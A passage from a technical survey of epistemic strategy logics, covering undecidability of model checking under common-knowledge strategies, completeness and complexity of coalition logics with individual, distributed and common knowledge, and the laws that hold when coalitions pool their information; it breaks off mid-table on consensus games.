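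In Dima and Ţiplea's proof for private observations, each play visits one cell of a Turing machine's tape. In the 2012 proof, a play lists a whole row of cells from left to right, one cell per step. Some rows are configurations of the machine M, and others are transitions, which record one step of M by marking the cell the head leaves and the cell it enters.

The next table shows one step of Shilov and Garanina's example, a machine that doubles a row of 1s. L and R mark the ends of the working space and B is a blank. The rule for this step is "in state q₁ on R, write 1, change to state q₂ and move right".

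| Row | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | L | 0 | 0 | R, head in q₁ | B |
| Transition | L | 0 | 0 | R, head leaves in q₁ | B, head arrives in q₂ |
| Next configuration | L | 0 | 0 | 1 | B, head in q₂ |

Agent 1 cannot see where the head is going or what its new state will be, so the transition looks to her like the configuration before it. Agent 2 cannot see the old state or the old symbol. In the cell that the head leaves, he sees what he would see if the new symbol were already there, so the transition looks to him like the configuration after it. Each step of M therefore takes two links:

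configuration —1— transition —2— next configuration —1— transition —2— …

If M halts, a chain leads from its initial configuration to a halting one. The converse also holds, even though links work in both directions and a chain may pass through configurations that M never reaches. Because M is deterministic, any two configurations joined by a chain lead to a common configuration after zero or more steps of M from each. A halting configuration leads only to itself, so if a chain joins the initial configuration to it, M must reach it.

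All the rows in a chain have the same length, which limits the machine to that many cells. For a given row, deciding whether a chain leads to a halting configuration takes only a polynomial amount of memory, and Shilov and Garanina prove that checking common knowledge at a given history is PSPACE-complete, even if formulas may also look a fixed number of steps ahead. (Their preprint prints the operator for common knowledge in the halting formula. The argument needs its dual, which is true if at least one linked history has the stated property.)

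The problem becomes undecidable when a formula can also express "at some later time", because a row may then be as long as the computation requires. In Diaconu and Dima's setting, one can write the halting question with strategic operators alone:

¬⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩□¬(start ∧ ¬⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩□¬halt)

Here start is true at the end of a row that encodes M's initial configuration, and halt is true at the end of a row that encodes a halting configuration. Both agents see when a row ends, and nothing changes afterwards. The outer operator requires an initial row, which can be of any length, and the inner one requires a halting row linked to it. The formula is true at the start of the game exactly when M halts on a blank tape.

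This argument depends on common knowledge because C_A covers chains of any length. A formula about the knowledge of individual agents can reach only as many links along a chain as it has nested knowledge operators, and checking such formulas stays decidable.

Because agents 1 and 2 have no choices, the difficulty comes only from requiring a strategy to succeed from all linked histories. The proof therefore also applies to the semantics of Belardinelli and colleagues, which has the same requirement. It does not cover the case where the members follow common-knowledge strategies but need to succeed only from the actual history. In a game with one action, ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩□φ would then mean only that φ holds on every continuation of the actual history, which is easy to check.

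### Linking whole histories or single states

In Diaconu and Dima's description, a common-knowledge strategy takes a history of common-knowledge observations as input. This could mean comparing whole histories for each agent and then forming chains of histories, as above, or forming chains of states and then comparing histories state by state. Their proof needs the first reading.

The two readings can give different results. Suppose a lamp is either red or blue for the whole game. Agent 2 sees its colour only at step one and agent 1 only at step two, and both know this schedule. After step two, the colour is common knowledge because both agents remember it. No chain of histories connects the red history to the blue one, since agent 2 can tell them apart from step one and agent 1 from step two. But the red and blue states look the same to agent 1 at step one and to agent 2 at step two. If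 one forms chains of states instead, the two histories match at every step, and the pair can never act on the colour.

With chains of states, the coalition behaves like a single observer who at each step sees only which group of connected states the play is in. Checking is decidable because the algorithm for pooled strategies works for any single observer. In the Turing machine game, however, this observer could not follow the computation. Agent 1 cannot distinguish a cell containing 0 from a transition cell where the head arrives at a 0, and agent 2 cannot distinguish that transition cell from a cell containing 0 and the head. The cells with and without the head would therefore fall into one group.

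The observer often can't distinguish enough states to be useful. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023), which looks for practical ways to compute strategies, considers basing coalition strategies on groups of connected states, but reports that in most models a single group would cover the whole state space. With only one group, a coalition can only follow a sequence of actions fixed in advance.

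No finite summary of this kind is enough for chains of histories. A new observation can break a chain at any link, and which histories stay connected depends on the whole chain, not just on the set of states where its histories end. Pooled strategies avoid this problem because no member can tell two histories apart exactly when no member can tell their states apart at any step. Combining the members' relations on states therefore gives the same result as combining them on histories.

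| What a member's action may depend on | Model checking |
|---|---|
| common knowledge, with chains of states | decidable |
| common knowledge, with chains of histories | undecidable |
| her own observations | undecidable |
| the observations of all members | decidable |

Every strategy allowed in one row of the table is also allowed in the rows below it, but the difficulty of checking does not simply rise or fall with the amount of information. Checking is decidable in the top and bottom rows because one observer, who learns something definite at each step, can replace the whole coalition.

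Model checking can remain decidable when agents have private observations, if those observations overlap enough. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) identifies a class of games in which individual strategies already behave much like common-knowledge strategies. In these games, every individual strategy prescribes the same actions after any two linked histories that share their first and last states. A finite game can then track sets of linked histories, and model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete for formulas that name only the agents who share information and coalitions of them.

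## 2012 to 2016: complete axioms for coalition power with group knowledge

Model checking tests whether a formula is true in one game. Logicians also want to know which formulas about group knowledge and ability are true in every game. Pauly had axiomatized one-step ability, and axioms for group knowledge were in the textbooks. But for years after van der Hoek and Wooldridge combined the two kinds of operator, nobody published a proof that the two sets of axioms together were enough to derive all these formulas. Goranko, Jamroga and van Drimmelen proposed axioms for ATL with individual and common knowledge in a 2004 workshop talk, without a published proof. Ågotnes and Alechina proved completeness for Coalition Logic with group knowledge in *Epistemic Coalition Logic* (2012), and corrected and extended the work in *Coalition Logic with Individual, Distributed and Common Knowledge* (2015).

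### Games without named actions

Their models keep the states and each agent's relation between states it cannot tell apart, but replace the actions with an effectivity function E. For every state s and coalition A, E(s)(A) contains the sets of states into which A can force the next state. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ is true at s if the set of states where φ holds is in E(s)(A). E must satisfy Pauly's four laws, and there must be a smallest set that the empty coalition can enforce, which is the set of possible next states. This last condition matters only in infinite models and is another form of the one that Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini added.

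Because the models have no actions, they cannot represent knowing how to achieve an outcome. Suppose that, besides the blind agent whose switch toggles the lamp, another blind agent has two buttons, one that turns the lamp on and one that turns it off. In every state, both agents can force the lamp to be on and can force it to be off, so their effectivity functions are the same, but only the agent with the buttons knows how to turn the lamp on.

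In these models, what an agent knows after a move need not depend on what she knew before it, so agents may forget. The logics therefore avoid the long chains of histories that make model checking undecidable under perfect recall.

### The axioms and what completeness means

All the systems contain Pauly's laws and the standard laws for each agent's knowledge. Under the knowledge laws, everything an agent knows is true, and she knows the consequences of what she knows. She also knows every theorem, what she knows, and what she does not know.

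Common knowledge needs one more axiom and one more rule:

- C_Aφ → E_A(φ ∧ C_Aφ): if φ is common knowledge, every member knows φ and knows that it is common knowledge.
- Induction: if ψ → E_A(φ ∧ ψ) is a theorem, so is ψ → C_Aφ.

The operator D_A obeys the same laws as individual knowledge, plus two more:

- D_{a}φ ↔ K_aφ: the distributed knowledge of a single agent is what she knows.
- D_Aφ → D_Bφ if B contains A: a larger group has at least as much distributed knowledge.

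CLK is the system with individual knowledge only. CLC adds common knowledge, CLD adds distributed knowledge, and CLCD adds both. Each system is complete in the same sense as Pauly's laws. Equivalently, if no contradiction can be derived from a formula, the formula is true in some model, which a completeness proof has to build.

For common knowledge, the result can hold only for single formulas. An example is the infinite list E_Ap, E_AE_Ap, E_AE_AE_Ap and so on, together with ¬C_Ap. Any finite part of this list is true in some model where a long enough chain leads to a state without p, but no state in any model makes the whole list true. Since a derivation uses only finitely many formulas, no derivation from the list can reach a contradiction.

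### Why common knowledge needs a finite model

The usual method is to build one large "canonical" model whose states are all the maximal consistent sets of formulas, meaning consistent sets that become inconsistent if any other formula is added. A formula should be true at a state exactly when the state contains it. This fails with common knowledge, because one of the states contains the whole infinite list above.

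Ågotnes and Alechina instead start from a single consistent formula and keep only the finitely many formulas that matter for it, such as its subformulas and their negations. Canonical states that agree on these formulas merge, which leaves a finite model. Each state can now be described by the conjunction of the formulas it contains, and any set of states by a disjunction of these conjunctions.

This makes the induction rule usable. Suppose every chain of A's uncertainty starting from some state stays within states that contain ψ, and let χ describe all states with this property. Then χ → ψ and χ → E_Aχ are derivable, so the induction rule yields χ → C_Aψ. The starting state therefore contains C_Aψ.

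The merged states also need effectivity functions. A merged state can stand for many canonical states, and what a coalition can enforce may differ between them. The 2012 definition used just one of these states, so the resulting effectivity function could depend on which one was chosen. In the 2015 version, a coalition other than N can enforce a set at the merged state only if it can do so in all the states merged there, while for N one such state is enough. This exception for N preserves the law that N can bring about whatever is not ruled out.

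### Why distributed knowledge needs a larger model

Distributed knowledge raises a different problem because it depends on the intersection of the members' relations, which ordinary modal formulas cannot identify. For example, suppose one model has two states, w where p is true and v where it is false, and neither a nor b can tell them apart. Another model has two copies of each state. In it, a cannot tell w₁ from v₁ or w₂ from v₂, and b cannot tell v₁ from w₂ or v₂ from w₁. From every state of either model, each agent considers one state with p and one without p possible, so w and w₁ satisfy the same formulas about individual and common knowledge. But at w₁ agent a can rule out v₂ and b can rule out v₁, so the pair has distributed knowledge of p, which it lacks at w.

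The axioms have the same limitation. They guarantee that a group can rule out every state that one of its members can, but they also allow it to rule out others. In the two-state model, all the axioms for D would still hold if we gave the pair of agents its own relation that separates w from v. Ågotnes and Alechina call this kind of structure a pseudomodel.

Ågotnes and Alechina first build a finite pseudomodel, then apply a known theorem that turns it into a genuine model by copying its states. The four-state model comes from the two-state pseudomodel in this way. They then carry the coalitions' abilities over to the new model. If a coalition could force the next state into a set X, it can now force it into the set of all copies of states in X. For example, an agent who could force the next state to be v can now force it to be v₁ or v₂, but can't control which. The new model may be infinite,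 so they have to check the condition on the empty coalition separately. The same construction works for CLCD, because copying also preserves common knowledge.

Wáng and Ågotnes (2020), in *Simpler completeness proofs for modal logics with intersection*, build a tree-like model directly, without first constructing a pseudomodel. Its states are finite paths through maximal consistent sets, and each step of a path is labelled with a group. Only one route joins any two points in a tree, so if neither a nor b can tell two states apart, the indistinguishability relations of a, b and the pair all follow that same route. The pair's relation is therefore the intersection of a's and b's by construction. The method extends to logics that also have an operator like common knowledge.

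### How hard it is to test a formula

A formula is satisfiable if it is true somewhere in at least one model. Testing this is decidable for all four logics.

| Logic | Knowledge operators | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| CLK | individual | PSPACE-complete |
| CLD | individual, distributed | PSPACE-complete |
| CLC | individual, common | EXPTIME-complete |
| CLCD | individual, distributed, common | EXPTIME-complete |

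The first row follows from the second, since CLK lies between Coalition Logic and CLD, which are both PSPACE-complete. The EXPTIME results combine Walther's 2005 upper bound for ATEL with a lower bound for common knowledge without coalitions. In each case, adding coalitions to a logic of group knowledge leaves the complexity class unchanged.

The PSPACE algorithm for CLD took more work, and the 2012 article only sketched it. The algorithm tries to build a state where the formula holds, along with every other state that this requires. If disjoint coalitions can enforce ψ₁, …, ψₖ respectively, some next state must satisfy all of these formulas. If a coalition that contains all of them cannot enforce χ, some next state must satisfy ψ₁, …, ψₖ and ¬χ. There can be exponentially many families of disjoint coalitions, but the algorithm explores one branch at a time and reuses the memory, and the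 depth of the search is at most proportional to the cube of the formula's length. Pauly's original algorithm for Coalition Logic worked with a set of formulas that can be exponentially large, a flaw that Hoang Nga Nguyen noticed and corrected.

### Two sets of laws side by side

None of the axioms so far mentions both knowledge and ability, and since the systems are complete, no valid law links the two. An agent may be able to turn on a lamp without knowing that she can, if for all she knows the lamp is broken. Even if it is common knowledge that φ implies ψ, a coalition that can enforce φ may be unable to enforce ψ, because the implication may fail in the next state.

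If ability is objective, limiting agents to uniform strategies would not add a law, because uniformity makes no difference to a single step from a given state. The requirement that an agent have the same actions in states that look alike to her adds no law either, because she can always be given duplicates of her existing actions without changing what any coalition can enforce.

Ågotnes and Alechina then study three axioms that do connect knowledge with ability. Each corresponds to a condition on the game:

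- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○φ → K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩○φ: an agent can enforce the same sets in any two states she cannot tell apart.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ → D_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ: a coalition can enforce the same sets in any two states that no member can tell apart.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ → C_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ: a coalition can enforce the same sets in any two states that a chain of its members' uncertainty connects.

Adding these to CLK, CLD and CLC gives CLK⁺, CLD⁺ and CLC⁺. Applied to the coalition N of all agents, the common-knowledge condition forces any two connected states to have the same possible next states, because what N can enforce depends only on what can happen next. So a game violates the condition if just one agent cannot tell a working lamp from a broken one, even if everyone else can.

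All three axioms describe knowing that one can achieve an outcome, rather than knowing how. The shell game satisfies all three conditions because g2 can force either a win or a loss in both q_L and q_R, even though he does not know which shell to pick.

Uniform play justifies the axioms only if ability is subjective. If it is, the argument given for pooled strategies yields the axioms for single agents and for distributed knowledge, even under Schobbens's general-knowledge semantics. The axiom for common knowledge requires the strategy to succeed from all connected states, as in Diaconu and Dima's semantics.

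But some laws of CLK⁺, CLD⁺ and CLC⁺ fail for subjective ability. If the blind agent with the switch is the only agent, light is not ruled out, yet he has no action that he knows will produce it, which violates Pauly's fourth law. Under Diaconu and Dima's semantics, coalition monotonicity fails too. Later logics, in which coalitions share their knowledge or know how to reach a goal, therefore start from different laws. In *Distributed Knowing How* (2025), even superadditivity fails, partly because two groups' plans may take different numbers of steps.

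The results for the extended systems are less settled. Ågotnes and Alechina show that CLD⁺ is PSPACE-complete but only conjecture that its axioms are complete. For CLC⁺, they prove that the axioms are complete and conjecture that satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete.

The printed completeness proofs for CLK⁺ and CLC⁺ also have a gap. In the finite model for CLC⁺, a coalition other than N can enforce a set only if it can do so in all states connected to the current one. A larger coalition has more connected states, so superadditivity can fail. For three agents and the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○p, the construction produces a state where a can enforce p alone but {a, b} cannot. The construction for CLK⁺ has a similar fault with the empty coalition. The axioms may still be complete, but these proofs do not show this.

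### Recent proof theory

Derivations can be hard to find even with a complete list of axioms, because they may pass through formulas unrelated to the conclusion. Sequent calculi are proof systems designed to avoid this. Their rules work on statements of the form "if all of these formulas hold, at least one of those does". The cut rule lets a proof use an intermediate formula and then drop it. If everything provable can be proved without cut, one can search for proofs by breaking the conclusion into smaller parts.

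Murai, Liu and Sano (2026), in *Analytic Cut in Epistemic Logics with Distributed Knowledge*, show that cut is indispensable for distributed knowledge over S5, the standard logic of knowledge, and over two logics of belief, K45 and KD45. Their counterexample is

K_a¬K_ap ∨ D_{a,b}p

Either a knows that she does not know p, or the pair has distributed knowledge of p. The proof splits on whether a knows p. If she does, the pair has distributed knowledge of p, and if she does not, she knows that she does not. Every proof in their systems uses the intermediate formula K_ap. This is expected for S5, which already needs cut with one agent, but the two belief logics need cut only once distributed knowledge is added.

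However, K_ap is part of the formula to be proved, and Murai and colleagues show that such "analytic" cuts are always enough, so the search for intermediate formulas stays finite. They also prove an interpolation theorem: whenever φ implies ψ, there is a formula χ such that φ implies χ, χ implies ψ, and χ contains only facts and agents that occur in both φ and ψ.

Belief needs more care than knowledge, because two people's beliefs can each be consistent but become inconsistent when pooled. The axioms for KD45 in the 1995 edition of a standard textbook did not account for this, and a later edition corrected them. Murai and colleagues list a sequent calculus for Coalition Logic with distributed knowledge as future work.

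*Logic of (Common or Distributed) Knowledge* (Shi 2025) gives complete axioms for arbitrary mixtures of common and distributed knowledge, such as what is common knowledge among several groups that each pool their information. The axioms rely on the fact that intersecting relations and chaining them together obey the laws of a lattice, a structure in which any two elements have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound.

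In *Comparing Knowledge*, Baltag and Smets (2025) study formulas A ⪯ B, which mean that group A has at least as much distributed knowledge as group B in the current state. If A ⪯ B and A ⪯ C, then A also knows at least as much as B and C together. If knowledge obeys S5, a group that knows at least as much as another always knows that it does, while the other group may not. Suppose a box contains a penny and a quarter, and everyone has heard that at least one shows heads. Alice sees only the penny and Bob only the quarter. If the penny shows tails, Alice can work out that the quarter shows heads, so she knows more than Bob and knows that she does. Bob sees heads on the quarter and cannot tell whether Alice knows more than he does. If both coins show heads, neither Alice nor Bob knows at least as much as the other, and neither of them knows this.

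The axioms are complete for S5, but completeness remains open when agents may not know what they do not know. Baltag and Smets call a subgroup an "epistemic free-rider" if the rest of the group already knows everything the subgroup knows. In the shell game, guesser g2 is a free-rider because g1 can tell apart every pair of states that g2 can. Only g2 can pick a shell, but this logic cannot express that because it has no operator for ability.

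## 2014 to 2016: the laws that hold when a coalition shares its knowledge

Pauly's laws can fail if ability requires a coalition to know that its strategy will work. The most striking failure is coalition monotonicity, because a coalition can become weaker by gaining a member. Between 2014 and 2016, several logicians studied which laws hold when the members of a coalition share what they know.

*Partial Information and Uniform Strategies* (van Ditmarsch and Knight, 2014) introduced three operators for different ways a coalition can cooperate. According to *Logics for strategic reasoning and collective decision-making* (Jiang, 2016), the members share their knowledge under the "communication" operator but not under the "active" and "passive" ones. Jiang and colleagues made sharing the only way to cooperate and asked which laws follow. They show that their ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ agrees with the communication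 operator on "next", "always" and "until". Jamroga pointed out an error in their 2015 paper, and the results below come from the corrected version and from Jiang's thesis.

### Two uses of the pooled history

Recall that h ≈_G h′ means that no member of the coalition G can tell the histories h and h′ apart, where each member remembers the states she has observed and the actions she has taken. Jiang and colleagues use this relation twice:

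- A strategy for a member of G picks one of her available actions after every history, and it must pick the same action after h and h′ whenever h ≈_G h′. A joint strategy contains one such strategy for each member.
- ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ is true at h if G has a joint strategy such that φ is true on every play that continues some h′ with h ≈_G h′ and follows the joint strategy from there on.

The strategies are the same as the pooled strategies of Dima and colleagues, except that a member's action may also depend on the members' past actions. Dima and colleagues used pooling in their 2010 logic to make model checking decidable, while Jiang and colleagues wanted to know how shared knowledge contributes to power.

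The language has no separate operator for knowledge because D_Gφ can be defined as ⟨⟨G⟩⟩(φ U φ), much as Jamroga and Ågotnes defined ordinary knowledge in terms of constructive knowledge. The formula requires φ to be true already in every history that the members together cannot rule out.

Formulas are true or false at a history, not just at a state, so when one strategic operator is nested inside another, the members still remember what they saw before the inner one applies. Otherwise, a guesser who saw the ball go left and then waited a round could have forgotten where it was by the time they had to pick.

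### How a larger coalition keeps its abilities

Suppose that G can enforce ○φ at h with a joint strategy F, and that a larger coalition H contains G. The members of G can keep their strategies, and the other members of H can do anything that H's pooled information allows. H can tell apart every pair of histories that G can, so F never prescribes different actions after two histories that H cannot tell apart. Every history that H cannot rule out at h is also one that G cannot rule out, so F succeeds after all of them and H can enforce ○φ too.

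Superadditivity follows in nearly the same way. Suppose G₁ can enforce ○φ, G₂ can enforce ○ψ, and the two groups share no members. When they unite, each member keeps the same strategy. The united coalition considers possible only histories that each group considered possible alone, so both φ and ψ hold in the next state.

Jiang and colleagues note that the properties hold "similarly" for □ and U. This is true for □, but for "eventually" (◇) only monotonicity carries over in the obvious form. Suppose day and night alternate whatever anyone does. One group can enforce ◇day and another can enforce ◇night, but together they cannot enforce ◇(day ∧ night). Regularity fails in the same game, because one group can enforce ◇day while everyone else can enforce ◇¬day. Neither failure depends on partial observation.

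### The second shell game

Jiang and colleagues motivate their semantics with the swapped shell game, in which g1 both sees and picks while g2 only waits. They argue that under most earlier semantics the pair cannot do what g1 can do alone, because those semantics require general or common knowledge. The pair does lose this ability under Diaconu and Dima's common-knowledge strategies, but keeps it if each member may act on her own observations.

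A small change to the game takes the ability away in this case too. Suppose the shuffler has a third option, hiding the ball in his sleeve. Guesser g1 would see this, but to g2 it looks the same as putting the ball under a shell. If the ball is in the sleeve, every pick loses.

Suppose the ball is under the left shell. Guesser g1 knows this, so ⟨⟨g1⟩⟩○win is true. Under Schobbens's semantics, the pair needs a joint strategy that wins from every history that at least one of them considers possible. Guesser g2 considers it possible that the ball is in the sleeve, where no action wins, so ⟨⟨{g1, g2}⟩⟩○win is false. Requiring common knowledge gives the same result. In both cases the pair cannot enforce a win that g1 can enforce alone, even though g2 only has to wait.

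If the pair pools its information, only h_L remains possible, and the pair can win. Jiang and colleagues are therefore right about the cause of the problem. General and common knowledge can shrink when a group grows, but distributed knowledge cannot.

The pooled relation restores monotonicity by limiting the histories from which a joint strategy must succeed, and members do not need to act on their pooled knowledge. In *Reducing Validity in Epistemic ATL to Validity in Epistemic CTL* (2013), a joint strategy has to succeed only from the histories that the members together cannot rule out, but each member follows it using only her own observations. The proofs of monotonicity and superadditivity still work, since a member who can follow a strategy alone can still follow it when others join.

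### The law for all agents together

Pauly's other laws are less affected. No coalition can enforce a contradiction. Regularity holds for "next" because if one group could enforce φ and an opposed group ¬φ, both would have to succeed from the actual history, where φ and ¬φ cannot both come true. These laws also hold under Schobbens's semantics, for the same reason.

The exception is the law that all agents together can bring about whatever is not ruled out. The 2015 paper does not list this law, and its language cannot express it because it has no empty coalition. Jiang's thesis includes the law, but the proof has all the agents follow one possible continuation of the actual history and does not check the other histories they cannot rule out. The law fails for the blind agent with a light switch when he is the only agent, just as it does for subjective ability.

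The law does hold if the pooled information of all the agents identifies the state where play began. Together they remember every action that anyone has taken, and each combination of actions leads to exactly one next state, so they can work out the whole history. They can then steer the play to any possible next state. The blind agent fails only because he does not know whether the lamp was on at the start.

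### Enforcing a result and knowing that it holds

Jiang and colleagues prove several laws that connect ability directly with distributed knowledge. One of them is

⟨⟨G⟩⟩○φ ↔ ⟨⟨G⟩⟩○D_Gφ

Whenever a coalition G can ensure that φ is true in the next state, it can also ensure that its members will then have distributed knowledge of φ. The converse is immediate, because whatever a group knows is true. To prove the first claim, let F be a joint strategy for G that ensures φ at the next step from a history h. Let k be any history, one step longer than h, to which F can lead, and let k′ be a history that looks the same as k to every member of G. We have to show that φ is true at k′.

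1. Remove the last step from k and from k′. The two shorter histories look the same to G, and both look the same as h, so F has to succeed from both.
2. In the last step of k, every member did what F prescribes. Since members remember their own actions and k′ looks the same as k, every member took the same action in the last step of k′.
3. F prescribes the same actions after both of the shorter histories, because they look the same to G. So the members also followed F in the last step of k′.
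4. F can therefore lead to k′ as well, and φ is true there.

Step 2 requires the members to remember their own actions. The blind agent has one button that turns the lamp on and another that turns it off, so she can ensure light by pressing the first. If she remembered only the states she had passed through, she could not tell afterwards which button she had pressed, because the lit room and the dark room look the same to her. Then ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○light would be true and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○K_a light false. If she also remembers her actions, she knows that the lamp is on because she knows which button she pressed.

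The truth clause also yields ⟨⟨G⟩⟩○φ ↔ D_G⟨⟨G⟩⟩○φ, for the reason given for pooled strategies. Combining the two laws gives

⟨⟨G⟩⟩○D_Gφ ↔ D_G⟨⟨G⟩⟩○φ

A coalition can bring it about that it knows φ exactly when it knows that it can bring about φ. For a single agent, it follows that K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩○φ is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○φ. Jamroga and Ågotnes introduced constructive knowledge to distinguish knowing that a strategy exists from knowing which one to use. That distinction does not arise here, because the operator already requires the agent to know which strategy works.

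The laws extend to "always". If G can keep φ true forever, it can do so while always having distributed knowledge that φ is true, by the argument above repeated at each step. For "until", the law ⟨⟨G⟩⟩(φ U ψ) ↔ D_G⟨⟨G⟩⟩(φ U ψ) is still valid, but a coalition that can reach a goal may be unable to ensure that it knows when it has done so. The agent in the windowless room can ensure that the lamp outside flashes, but she cannot ensure that she ever knows it is flashing.

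### Where the step-by-step laws fail

ATL's laws for "always" and "eventually" reduce a long-term goal to single moves. They fail under this semantics even for one agent, so coordination problems do not explain the failure.

A four-state game, simplified from Jiang's countermodels, is enough to show this. State q always leads to r, q′ always leads to r′, and the play then stays there. Nobody has a choice of actions. Agent a cannot tell q from q′ but can tell r from r′. The table gives three ways to assign a basic fact p to the states, each making one implication false at q.

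| States where p is true | Implication that is false at q | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| q, r, r′ | p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○⟨⟨a⟩⟩□p → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□p | a considers q′ possible, where p is false |
| q | p ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇p → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇p | if play had begun in q′, p would never be true |
| q′, r | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇p → p ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇p | p is false at q, and if play had begun in q′, p would never be true again |

In the first two rows, p is true but the agent does not know it, so her ability has to cover the other state as well. The third row is harder to repair. There, p is certain to be true either now or at the next step, but there is no single moment at which it is true in every case the agent considers possible.

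### The repaired laws

For "always", it is enough to replace φ by the coalition's knowledge of φ:

⟨⟨G⟩⟩□φ ↔ D_Gφ ∧ ⟨⟨G⟩⟩○⟨⟨G⟩⟩□φ

For "eventually", Jiang and colleagues have one condition that is necessary and another that is sufficient:

⟨⟨G⟩⟩◇φ → ¬D_G¬φ ∨ ⟨⟨G⟩⟩○⟨⟨G⟩⟩◇φ

D_Gφ ∨ ⟨⟨G⟩⟩○⟨⟨G⟩⟩◇φ → ⟨⟨G⟩⟩◇φ

If G can enforce ◇φ, then either its members' pooled information leaves open that φ is true now, or G can move to a state from which it can still enforce ◇φ. Conversely, G can enforce ◇φ if it knows that φ is true now or can make such a move. The corresponding laws for "until" are

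⟨⟨G⟩⟩(φ U ψ) → ¬D_G¬ψ ∨ (D_Gφ ∧ ⟨⟨G⟩⟩○⟨⟨G⟩⟩(φ U ψ))

D_Gψ ∨ (D_Gφ ∧ ⟨⟨G⟩⟩○⟨⟨G⟩⟩(φ U ψ)) → ⟨⟨G⟩⟩(φ U ψ)

The table shows why neither condition for "eventually" is both necessary and sufficient. In the second row, a considers it possible that p is true now, but she cannot enforce ◇p. In the third row, she can enforce ◇p, although she does not know that p is true now and has no suitable next move. The formulas cannot express which of the possible histories have already met the goal. The algorithm for pooled strategies records this in its pairs (R₁, R₂).

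The gap closes when the coalition always knows whether φ is true. Then "G considers φ possible", "φ is true" and "G knows φ" are equivalent, and the original law for "eventually" holds again. This is true in the shell game, because both guessers can see whether they have won. Whether the ball goes left or right, the pair can then win in one step, so by the sufficient condition it can also win from the start.

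### Why the proof has to choose one plan per class

The difficult half of the law for "always" is the implication from right to left. Suppose G knows φ at h and has a joint strategy F¹ whose first move leads only to histories where ⟨⟨G⟩⟩□φ is true. At each of those histories, G has a strategy that keeps φ true from then on. The proof combines these into one strategy, in which G makes its first move according to F¹ and then follows the strategy for the history it has reached. Jiang credits the idea for this construction to van Ditmarsch and Knight.

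As printed, the proof chooses a continuation for each history separately, which can produce a plan the coalition cannot follow. Suppose after the first move G cannot tell k from k′, and "press left from now on" and "press right from now on" would each keep φ true from both. If the proof assigns the left plan to k and the right plan to k′, the joined strategy keeps φ true in every case, but it prescribes different actions after two histories that look the same to G, so it does not meet the definition of a strategy.

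The repair is to choose one continuation for each class of histories that G cannot tell apart. Such a continuation always exists, because ⟨⟨G⟩⟩□φ at k requires a strategy that works from every history that looks like k to G. The joined plan is then uniform, provided that G can always tell a history that F¹ can reach from one that F¹ cannot reach. The proof of the law for "next" established this condition, which again depends on the members remembering their own actions. The proofs of the sufficient conditions for "eventually" and "until" need the same correction.

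The repaired law also needs the use of the pooled relation that monotonicity did not need. An example is the original shell game at q_0, where g2 picks, with the goal of never reaching q_lose. Under the 2013 definition, where members act on their own observations, the pair can achieve this after the ball has gone left, since "g2 picks left" works from the only history that the pair considers possible. The pair can also achieve it after the ball has gone right, so the right side of the law is true at q_0. The left side is false, because g2 would have to choose the correct shell in both cases, which it cannot tell apart. The coalition can combine its continuations into one strategy only if each member may act on what any member learns later.

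Under Schobbens's semantics, the law fails in the other direction. Suppose one member of a pair can lock a door or leave it open, and the other cannot see which he does. If he locks it, an alarm stays quiet forever, and if he leaves it open, the alarm stays quiet for one more step and then rings. At the start, the pair can keep the alarm quiet forever by locking the door. But once he has locked it, his partner still considers it possible that the door is open, so under Schobbens's clause the pair no longer has the ability to keep the alarm quiet forever, even though it has followed its plan.

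| Semantics | The strategy must succeed from | A member's action may depend on | Monotonicity and superadditivity for "next" | Repaired law for "always" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schobbens, with perfect recall | every history that at least one member considers possible | her own observations | fail | fails |
| *Reducing Validity in Epistemic ATL to Validity in Epistemic CTL* | every history that no member can rule out | her own observations | hold | fails |
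| Jiang and colleagues | every history that no member can rule out | the members' pooled information | hold | holds |

### How much sharing the laws assume

Jiang and colleagues describe the members as sharing their knowledge before they act. Their semantics also requires sharing after the start, because ⟨⟨{g1, g2}⟩⟩◇win is true at q_0 in the shell game only if g2's later pick may depend on what g1 sees after the start. The 2013 definition is closer to a single meeting, where the members use everything they know so far to choose a plan and then separate.

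Alechina, Dastani and Logan observe in *Decidable Model Checking with Uniform Strategies* that strategies based on pooled knowledge assume free and unlimited communication among the members before every choice of action. As with the virtual supervisor of the 2010 logic, this communication does not affect what the members know when they later act alone.

Jiang and colleagues did not determine how hard it is to check formulas under their semantics. Jiang expected the problem to be decidable because of the earlier results on communicating coalitions. She also reports a method by Ruan and Thielscher (2012) for writing actions into the states, so that comparing states alone gives the same relation between histories. In a finite game, each state only needs to record the latest actions, so the 2010 algorithm should also apply here.

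Their paper partly answers which kind of group knowledge a coalition needs to achieve its goals. Distributed knowledge is enough to recover most of the familiar laws, provided that members share what they know freely and completely. The paper leaves open what happens when members share nothing, or only part of what they know.

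## 2014 to 2025: restricting or sharing information so that checking is possible again

No algorithm can check in general what a coalition can enforce when its members share nothing and each acts on her own observations. The proof depends on a chain of look-alike histories that grows with every step of the game. Since 2014, logicians have found several conditions that make checking decidable even though members still act on private observations. Each condition breaks the chain, limits its length or makes its length irrelevant.

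### Gaps that always close

Berwanger and Mathew study a team of players against Nature, which chooses among the possible next states and so also stands in for any opponents. The players have common knowledge of the state after a history if every history linked to it ends in the same state, though they may still disagree about how the play got there. A knowledge gap is a stretch of rounds in which the players never have common knowledge of the state. Berwanger and Mathew require every gap in every play to end.

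Consensus games show why the state has to be common knowledge and not merely known to everyone. In these games all players choose from the same actions and lose at once if their choices differ. Suppose that there are two players, that each can choose "in" or "out", and that each has seen either a light or a dark signal. Three histories are possible:

| History | Player 1 saw | Player 2 saw | If both choose "out" |
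|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | light | light | they lose |
| h₂ | light | dark | they win |
| h₃ | dark | dark | they win |

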